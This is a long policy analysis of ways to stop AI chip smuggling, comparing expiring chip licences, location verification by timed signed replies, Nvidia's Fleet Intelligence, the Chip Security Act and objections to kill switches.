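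The extra detail from FLOP meters has little value for stolen and smuggled chips, because an authority would want a diverted chip to stop whether it was training a model or forecasting the weather. Counting clock cycles is enough for that. FLOP meters are useful for letting owners keep their chips while limiting what they train on them.

### A firmware update or a new chip

Petrie's main reason for using firmware was speed. He estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six months, and that deployment was possible within a year. He thought the work would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to its gaming cards in 2021, because those had to distinguish mining from many other kinds of work. Dedicated hardware would resist attack better but would take two to four years. The CNAS report had earlier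 estimated that adequate hardware security would take between 18 months and four years, and it also suggested starting with firmware, on chips bound for places where the risk of diversion was high.

The proposal depends on security features that the chip already has. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 describes secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the chip has the features he rates as essential, although he could not tell how much protected memory was free for recording licences. Firmware and hardware licensing could use the same licence files and application process, so a government could start with firmware and switch to hardware later without changing the rules for owners.

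A firmware update could also cover chips that customers already have, but only if the customers install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or make the update a condition of easy approval for future purchases, or that a chipmaker could tie it to the warranty. These measures would have little effect on a company in China with a rack of smuggled H100s, because it has no warranty to lose, does not apply for export licences and can keep the old firmware. The update would therefore protect only against the future diversion of chips that are now with legitimate customers.

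Delay therefore has a lasting effect, because chips sold before the rule starts would not need licences. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that growth continued and every chip sold after a certain day needed a licence, older chips would still hold about half of the world's Nvidia computing power ten months later. After twenty months they would hold about a quarter, if nobody had retired any. O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that can work on existing machines because they worry about the same growing stock.

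The year Petrie estimated for firmware ended in 2025, and his range for hardware runs from 2026 to 2028. No AI chip was known to have offline licensing by December 2026, so the estimates remain untested. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI computing, still described hardware-embedded enforcement as "largely theoretical".

The closest commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, has meanwhile disappeared. It let customers buy digital licences that unlocked extra functions in Intel's Xeon server processors, and advocates of offline licensing often cite it. Intel archived the public repository for its software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*. That looks like a commercial decision and is not evidence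 that the licences failed technically. The precedent was always imperfect, though, because Intel's customers paid to add functions to a processor they had bought, whereas offline licensing would stop a chip from working at all without a valid licence.

### Designs since 2024

O'Gara and colleagues wrote their paper after an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Kulp and Petrie are both co-authors, and the paper combines their work. It describes any licensing system as having licences, meters and "throttling actions", which are whatever the chip does when it has no valid licence. The chip could slow down or lose one capability, such as fast transfers to memory, instead of stopping completely. A slower chip would harm an honest owner less if a renewal arrived late, but it would also leave a smuggler's customer with something useful.

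The paper leaves open how well existing secure boot technology would protect a licence system, how an authority would manage licences for hundreds of thousands of chips, and how much work each licence should allow. Smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals.

In *Embedded Off-Switches*, Petrie proposes moving the check from the firmware into the circuits that do the computing. Thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip would each have their own allowance and control a simple but necessary function, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. This is meant to force an attacker to defeat most of the blocks instead of one central check. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

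The licence procedure closely resembles the fallback in his earlier paper. A block's allowance is zero whenever the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authority, which returns a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature, adds to its allowance, and subtracts one for each operation it performs. There are so many possible numbers that the chance of an old licence working again is negligible, and the main design stores no record of past licences.

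Petrie calls the result an off-switch, but it disables a chip by not renewing its licence. He takes this approach because he sees no reliable way to get an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

The new procedure is harder on owners when a data centre loses both its power and its connection to the authority. Every block would then restart at zero and need a new licence for a new number, and the operator could not have kept spare licences. Petrie proposes licences lasting days so that a data centre can survive a broken connection, and suggests satellite links or physically transporting storage devices as a backup. Each exchange would also take about 10 kilobytes of data out of the chip, which Petrie concedes may worry operators of data centres deliberately cut off from outside networks.

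Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious project that began with a concept by David "davidad" Dalrymple. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the mechanism without ruining the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. A month later, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published an interim report on the idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). The final version, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned, came out in three parts in 2025.

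*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these parts. Each AI chip is placed in a sealed enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and everything outside, and can examine all the data and instructions that pass. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

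Such a processor could require a licence for any use of the chip, or only for particular activities, such as a very large training run. It could also refuse to let the chip operate unless the owner had updated its firmware recently, perhaps within the last three months. Firmware would then expire as licences do, so owners could not avoid new restrictions by keeping an old version.

The authors also suggest that a chip whose licence lapses could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a minimum of permitted computing that no authority could take away. It might allow the chip to work in small clusters, or to run specific models that the authorities had approved as safe. This would help a legitimate owner in a dispute with the licensing authority. It would also let a smuggler's customer keep using diverted chips for small jobs, though not for frontier training if the limits held. That might be acceptable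 to anyone who thinks the main danger of diversion is large training runs, but not to someone who wants smuggling to become worthless.

This design would take by far the longest to deliver because of its sealed enclosure and extra processor. Its designers say that very high physical security could take several years to achieve and that early versions may have to compromise on it.

### Uses beyond diversion

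The proposals had aims beyond dealing with stolen and smuggled chips. Petrie's 2024 abstract begins with preventing the unregulated training of potentially dangerous models, and he notes that if a frontier system proved dangerous, regulators could delay new licences for chip owners in general. CNAS saw export control enforcement as a promising early use and hoped the same mechanisms would later help enforce international agreements on AI. In a press article that CNAS (2024) reposted, Fist compared the mechanisms with the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests and so make test bans enforceable. The comparison suits attestation and location checks better than licences, because a seismometer can detect a test but not stop it.

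FlexHEGs are mainly for agreements between states. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the series, that the technology's most distinctive advantages would be in international governance. A government might, for example, prove that it had trained no model above an agreed size while revealing nothing else about its work. A chip might accept a licence or a new rule only if several states had signed it together. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a comprehensive system of this kind assumes that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that major states are very unlikely to agree to one unless they come to believe AI is that dangerous.

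*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the broadest use of expiring licences, a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". One of the team belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Under their plan, a national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a budget of computing operations (FLOP). Owners who used up the budget would need approval for more, and this could be automatic in normal times. To impose a pause, the authority would stop giving approval. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour offline licensing because firmware could deliver it within a year, a figure they take from Petrie, and because it works at sites with no internet connection. However, they rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low.

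A budget for each chip is an awkward way to limit a training run, which uses many chips at once. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a typical threshold in regulatory proposals. At the speeds assumed earlier, 30,000 H100s would reach it in under ten days, and each chip would use fewer than two of Petrie's example licences. The same chips could use the same licences for thousands of small, harmless jobs, and the meters would show no difference. To catch the large run, the authority would have to know which chips were working together and on what. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn of a version of this problem, in which a developer slices a large run into pieces that each stay under a cap.

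A pause also needs far wider coverage than a measure against diversion. To make smuggling less attractive, the American government could require licences only for chips exported to countries where chips often go missing, and it could give trusted owners long licences. A chip in a Texas data centre would not need a licence unless there was reason to fear that someone would steal or export it. A general pause would have to stop that chip too, even if its owner had broken no rule. Its licences would also have to be short, or the owner could keep using it for months after the pause began.

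Licences alone also could not bind a country that makes its own chips, since it could make some without the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues expect that an international system would have to monitor every relevant chip factory and keep a register of powerful chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise add a global register, a record of who has held each chip, and limits on production.

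## The case for location checks and ordinary enforcement

A government can prosecute a chip smuggler without being able to disable the chips, but it needs to learn that they are missing, which customer was supposed to have them and who passed them on. Supporters of location verification want to make those facts much easier to establish and to give inspectors and prosecutors the means to act on them, without giving anyone the power to disable a chip.

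Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist argue for this approach in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). They want chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. They also recommend stricter vetting of customers, a duty to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands, better intelligence on smugglers, rewards for informers and more money for BIS. None of these measures would stop a chip from working, but Fist does not oppose disablement on principle, having earlier co-written *Secure, Governable Chips*, which proposed operating licences.

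Grunewald and Fist think BIS could start under its existing powers, by making periodic proof of location a condition of importing chips. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, the tracking bill that Congress was about to vote on in December 2026, have much the same aim but want Congress to order the Commerce Department to act. One of them, the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, originally wanted to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting.

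Part of the appeal of location checks is that mistakes do little harm. If a network fault makes an honest owner's chip miss a check, the owner has to answer some questions or let in an inspector while the chip keeps working, whereas the same mistake by a licensing authority could halt a data centre. Location checks might also be quick to introduce. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, that the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and take as little as six months. Those are advocates' figures, and critics reply that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. The two sides disagree partly about whether the chips need redesigning at all.

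### Timing a signed reply

Satellite navigation works poorly for locating a data centre chip, because the signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls. Most proposals rely on timing instead. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

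Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a challenge, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Every extra millisecond on the round trip adds 100 kilometres to that limit.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore but is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A landmark in Singapore that sends it a message must wait at least 26 milliseconds for the reply. Relaying the messages through a computer in Singapore would not help the owner, because the signal would still have to go to Shenzhen and back. He cannot prepare the reply in advance, because he does not know the random number. He can easily make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but to make it seem nearer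 he would have to get the secret key out of the chip and into a machine close to the landmark.

Real responses take longer than this calculation assumes, because cables do not run in straight lines, routers delay data, and the chip needs time to sign. The server measures only the total time, so all of it has to be counted as travel. A chip 300 kilometres away needs at least 3 milliseconds for the round trip. If signing and router delays add another 7, the total is 10 milliseconds, and the test shows only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Repeating the test many times and keeping the fastest result removes most of the router delay, but not the signing time or the time added by detours in the cable.

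This imprecision matters most near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark there could come from a chip in much of southern China. The reply would have to arrive within one millisecond to narrow the limit to 100 kilometres, so the landmarks need to be close to the data centres. IAPS estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, or between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year in total. Transformer adds that a demonstration with H100s used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that existing servers could provide some of them.

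Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared this method with its rivals in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Timed replies, backed by physical inspections to investigate leads, did better than inventory software, video inspections or having owners post chips to an inspector. They concluded that the system's cost would be feasible but "non-trivial", and that it would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. But they found "significant shortcomings" that they thought had received too little attention.

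They recommend that a single body keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, and that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The only large system in use in late 2026 belonged to Nvidia.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. A customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which sends readings to an online portal hosted by Nvidia. The portal shows the customer how busy its chips are, how they are configured and which are failing. The product became generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's technical description also covers attestation and an inventory of chips that the customer can group by physical site.

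The software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, relaying Reuters, reports that this is about as accurate as estimating a computer's location from its internet address. That is usually accurate enough to identify the country when the owner is honest, but it gives little indication of how reliable the estimate would be if the owner tried to falsify it.

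According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian report, the program works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but its attestation covers only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The attestation therefore excludes the H100 and H200, the two Hopper chips in Operation Gatekeeper. The H100 demonstration relied on attestation, so the gap is in the software.

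In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software if they want to become official partners, a status that brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners must use it too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

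On 30 November, the day before Congress began questioning Nvidia's executives, the company extended the requirement to every "neocloud" (a firm that specialises in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system will verify the identity and location of chips during BIS audits, and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia did not disclose any penalties for non-compliance, give a start date, or explain how it would establish location during an audit.

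Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. At the prices assumed earlier, the intermediary in the Super Micro case alone could have bought about 50,000, so the coverage is still small.

Fleet Intelligence only takes readings. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports Nvidia's assurance that the program does not change how the chips work. A smuggler's customer can wipe it from the server. The portal would then show that the chips had stopped reporting, but not where they went. An investigator also cannot tell from a chip's location who is renting it over the internet.

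Nvidia's strongest sanction is to refuse further sales. That would hurt a legitimate cloud company that hopes to buy the next generation of chips, but not a front company that has already delivered its last shipment. Nvidia also hosts the data and profits from the customers it is supposed to monitor, the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

### The Chip Security Act

In early May 2025 Foster was planning a bill that would have led to rules for tracking exported chips and rules to stop chips from starting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The start-up rules would have been a way of disabling chips, though not necessarily through licences that expire.

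The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May, kept the tracking and reduced the rest to a study. Commerce would have had to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If it found additional mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years of completing the study. Those mechanisms could have included offline licensing.

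Foster co-sponsored the House version, which followed a week later. Its supporters then loosened the text over several drafts. In July a House draft substitute added on-site checks to the list of acceptable mechanisms. By August a further draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, had given Commerce a year to act instead of 180 days.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment became public. The vote was 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill also responded to a congressional report that concluded the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model.

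That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A few weeks after Foster's statement, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes his account more plausible, at least for simple tracking.

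On 28 June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. His version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), differs from Cotton's bill on most of the points relevant here.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
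| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | On-site audits, assurances from a trusted company, timed replies, or another method that Commerce accepts |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Exporters must make them | Commerce may require them |
| Ways to alter how illicitly acquired chips work | Commerce must study them | No such study |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
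| Off switches | No provision | The Act does not direct Commerce to require them |

Under the June text, Commerce must require exported chips to have a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism can be outside the chip, so Commerce could accept regular stocktaking at the customer's site, although Senator Elizabeth Warren described the measure as tagging every chip that leaves the country. The duty also applies only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce itself makes to Congress after 210 days.

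From the second year, Commerce would have to study possible improvements, including methods that prevent "tampering, disabling, or other manipulating" of the chips. That phrase refers to protecting chips from interference, not to disabling smuggled ones. Commerce would also have to study any other method against unauthorised use that the Secretary of Commerce thinks appropriate, and estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates from the committee's similar text that improved mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman claims no legal experience, but the deadlines in the June text give the same result.

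Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) This wording would also cover an expiring chip licence. But the Act would not forbid any of these mechanisms. Another clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law, and a chipmaker could still adopt chip licences voluntarily.

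The Act also would not apply to chips inside the United States. A smuggler who buys chips there and hides the export, as the Operation Gatekeeper network allegedly did, will not install a tracking mechanism before shipping them. Chipmakers could close this gap only by putting the same firmware in every chip they sold, wherever the buyer was. Commerce could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and if some further conditions were met.

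As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not published the final defence bill and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose approval the chip measures needed, gave it on 3 December. Her sources said the chip bills had "minimal changes" and expected the package within days. She describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the choice of methods in the June text, but the details could still differ. The House had already passed its own defence bill, which as of 23 November contained nothing comparable to the Senate's proposed ban on exporting powerful chips to China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act was likely but not certain to become law.

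### Inspectors, money and informers

Location checks produce leads, and someone has to follow them up. In June 2025 BIS had a total budget of $191 million, which the White House had asked Congress to raise by 64 per cent to $313 million. Enforcement received only about $55 million. Grunewald and Fist estimate in their CNAS report that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. They add that the enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even after BIS took on new controls against Russia and on AI chips in 2022. They think extra money would probably pay for itself, because several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to fines of more than $200 million.

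Inspections could improve without many more inspectors. Suppose a data centre has sold 100 of its 1,000 servers. An inspector who picks 30 of the 1,000 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one that was sold, since the chance that all 30 are still there is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. This works only if the inspector chooses the servers and checks for an attestation from each of the 30, which a replica could not produce.

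Rehman objects that the Act refers to "periodic" audits, which could mean visits the owner knows about well in advance. The owner would then have time to stage replicas, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Commerce could require random visits when it writes the detailed rules, but the June text does not oblige it to.

Informers could expose schemes that inspections would miss. A large diversion needs warehouse workers, drivers, accountants and sales staff, and any of them may know that the paperwork is false. In April 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bipartisan Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations. CNAS's model is the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty and has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011. At those rates, a $200 million fine for chip smuggling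 would earn the informer $20 million to $60 million. Grunewald and Fist also propose letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

Whistleblower rewards would directly address the delay in detection, which would help offline licensing as much as it would help prosecution. They are less useful when nobody can collect the fine. Shell companies often dissolve after the last shipment, and a defendant may be abroad, as Chang is. The whistleblower bill was not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill.

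Money and information do not help much if officials are reluctant to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the American government cares about restricting China's access to chips. Expiring licences likewise depend on the authority being willing to withhold renewal.

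### After a chip goes missing

Location checks would help most in cases like Megaspeed's. The Singapore police could not tell from their records whether its servers had left Malaysia. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed deployed, but outsiders had only his word for it. A landmark server in Malaysia could have tested each chip in seconds. If every chip had replied quickly enough, investigators could have ruled out diversion and concentrated on who was using the chips remotely.

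A chip that does not respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage, switched off to save power or behind a badly configured firewall. A few missing responses from a large data centre are therefore weak evidence of smuggling. If 500 chips stop responding in the same week, there is good reason to send an inspector, and Nvidia or BIS could halt further sales in the meantime.

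Halting further sales could prevent a great deal of smuggling. A front company that buys 1,000 chips a month and ships them all to China would divert 24,000 over two years, but only 3,000 if missed location checks exposed it after three months. The smugglers would then have to start again with a new company, new paperwork and a supplier who may be more suspicious. But if they managed to do that every three months, eight front companies in succession would still divert 24,000 chips.

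Whatever the number, the chips that got through would keep working. American officials cannot search a data centre in China, and Chinese authorities have shown no wish to enforce American export controls. By the time anyone asks about a chip that has stopped responding, it has usually been in transit for days or weeks. Prosecutors can then charge the people who sent it, if they can catch them, and Commerce can put the buyer on the Entity List, but the buyer can still train models on the chip until it wears out.

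## The case against building a means of disablement into chips

Opponents of disablement fear that any mechanism able to stop a smuggled chip from working in China could also stop one that belongs to a hospital, a bank or a company the government dislikes. They consider this a greater harm than letting the smuggled chip keep working.

The best-known statement of this view is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. A back door is a hidden way round a system's security, and a "kill switch" is a remote off switch. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the post and seemed to be addressing American lawmakers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* connects the post to a lawmaker's proposal for location checks and restrictions on starting chips. That proposal matches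 Bill Foster's original plan.

Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He called such controls a gift to hackers and a "permanent flaw beyond user control", and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. He did not object to features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them.

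Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing such a mechanism, because customers would probably pay less for a chip that someone else can disable, and Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether or not anyone later smuggles it. But security engineers and civil liberties groups without a commercial interest have made similar arguments about other technologies.

### Nvidia's position since 2025

Nvidia's position on checking where its chips are has changed considerably. When it announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, it repeated that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. The software was optional then, but Nvidia has since decided to require foreign neoclouds to use it. Reber's post had praised software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. These cloud companies will know about Fleet Intelligence, but their consent means less if they cannot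 get chips without it.

When Nvidia's location-tracking software first appeared, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia might find a smuggled chip in China but could not switch it off. Nvidia is not known to have gained that ability since.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the government sets policy and that the company's responsibility is to "comply fully", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). He was talking about American policy in general and did not say that he would welcome a law requiring chip licences, though Nvidia would presumably obey one.

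### Attackers and insiders

Reber argues mainly that a built-in control gives attackers a single target. He mentions Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors that governments and companies hurried to repair, and says the law rightly expects companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them.

His historical example is the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the American government promoted from 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw. Each call had to include a block of data that would let investigators identify the chip and recover its key, but the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try about 65,000 fake blocks in under an hour and find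 one that passed. This let users keep the encryption and shut the government out, but it did not let criminals listen to other people's calls. The example is therefore stronger evidence that owners can evade a built-in control than that outsiders can capture one.

*Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report by fifteen cryptographers and security engineers, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, gives Reber better support. It responded to proposals to give police access to encrypted messages. It warned that such access would make systems more complex, and so more likely to have flaws, and that whoever held the keys would become an attractive target. A chip licence reveals none of the owner's data, so a breach at a licensing authority would not expose anyone's messages, but both warnings still apply.

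Supporters of offline licensing can reply that Reber was criticising a different mechanism. He wrote about controls that disable chips remotely without the user's knowledge or consent. Chip licensing could be entirely public, and the authority would stop a chip by withholding its next licence, without sending it a command. An attacker would therefore have no stop command to forge or replay. Even if he stole the authority's signing key, he could only create more licences to keep chips running, which would help smugglers but would not shut down a hospital's chips.

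To stop a lawful owner's chip, an attacker would have to prevent every valid licence from reaching it until its current allowance ran out. The attacker might flood the authority's servers with traffic, or break into the computer that loads licences at the data centre. Both attacks take time, and the owner can meanwhile get licences another way, if necessary on a drive. With a remote off switch, by contrast, a forged command could disable thousands of chips before anyone noticed.

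The reply is mostly right, but Petrie's 2024 design would need one repair. His chips accept only licences with a higher number than the last one they used. Someone with the signing key could issue a licence with a tiny allowance and the highest number the chip can store. If that licence were loaded, the chip would use up the allowance and then reject every genuine licence, because none could have a higher number. The designers could prevent this by making the chip refuse large jumps in licence number. Petrie's later design avoids the problem because each licence answers a fresh random number.

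Nvidia's firmware signing is already a single point of failure, because a careless update or a stolen signing key could disable a great many of its chips. Owners protect themselves by trying an update on a few machines and waiting before they install it on the rest. They could not put off renewing a chip licence for long, because the chips would stop working when the old one expired.

Insiders are a harder problem. An employee who can remove a company from the list of approved renewals can halt its chips without forging anything. A government can do the same by pressuring whoever signs the renewals. In terms of Reber's comparison, the dealer no longer has a remote control for the brake, but the car needs a new code from him every week.

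Making licensing optional would meet the objection about consent. An owner who feared theft could switch it on and ask the authority to stop renewals if the servers were stolen. This would work against theft but not smuggling, because a front company would leave the feature off. Licensing can work against smuggling only if it is mandatory, which is what Reber objects to.

### Outages

A licensing authority could also disable lawful chips by accident. Its servers might fail, it might lose its signing key, or a clerk might enter the wrong serial numbers.

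Accidental failures of this kind have happened elsewhere. In December 2018 tens of millions of people in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day because a digital certificate had expired in software that Ericsson supplied to the network operator O2.

A large training run would be especially vulnerable if renewals stopped. Suppose a company uses 30,000 chips with the 6.8-day licences in Petrie's example, with evenly spread expiry times and no spares. About 184 chips would halt in the first hour, and nearly 9,000 would have stopped after two days. Because the chips exchange results at every step, the first halts might force the whole run to pause until the company replaced those chips or reorganised the work.

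Reber lists many things that depend on Nvidia's products, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and games consoles. The list makes a switch sound more dangerous than most proposals for chip licences would be. Scanners and consoles can use chips far less powerful than those that export controls cover, and a licensing rule could leave such products out. But hospitals and public agencies also rent computing from data centres full of controlled chips, and they might not know that the service depended on licences until it failed.

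The usual remedy is to hold some licences in reserve. In Petrie's 2024 design, one spare licence on each machine would keep the company in the example running through a failure of 6.8 days, and four would last nearly a month. The internet's address system relies on a similar precaution. ICANN, the organisation that manages the top level of domain names, normally uses its main signing key to produce about three months of signatures at a time. When a faulty safe delayed a signing session by several days in February 2020, websites kept working because the earlier signatures were still valid.

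Reserves of licences would also keep diverted chips running for longer, so a regulator could not make them very large without weakening the measure. In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip would lose its reserve in a power cut, because its security blocks need new licences after every restart.

Expiry at least gives honest owners more warning than a remote off switch would. They can see how much work each chip has left, so they can complain or move urgent jobs elsewhere before it stops. Very short licences would leave them little time to do so.

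### Foreign buyers and the dispute over the H20

Foreign customers may not want chips that need the U.S. government's continuing approval. Nvidia warned in its post that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and China had already raised the issue before the post appeared.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risk of back doors in the H20 chip and submit supporting documents. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume sales of the chip to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator's statement, which TRT World (2025) quotes, referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's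 technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or let anyone access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, so this one did not by itself ban the H20 or establish that the chip was unsafe.

Pressure on buyers soon followed. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged local companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

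It is hard to tell how much of this was due to fear of back doors. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were offended when Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that the United States was not selling China its best chips. The security complaint may have been sincere, or it may have been a pretext for a policy that Beijing wanted anyway.

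A proposal in Congress was enough to give a foreign regulator grounds to question a chip that, by Nvidia's account, had no such controls. A real mechanism would give regulators better grounds, and Nvidia could no longer flatly deny having one. But China restricted the chips even though they had no licensing mechanism, so leaving one out did not protect Nvidia's sales there.

According to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026), Huang told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that a ban on all chip sales to China would lead the country to build up its own industry, and he has said that allowing American sales there would keep China dependent on American technology. He had earlier complained that a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion was effectively closed to American companies, so Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. His argument is about sales bans, but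 it could also apply to chip licences if buyers disliked them enough to buy other chips.

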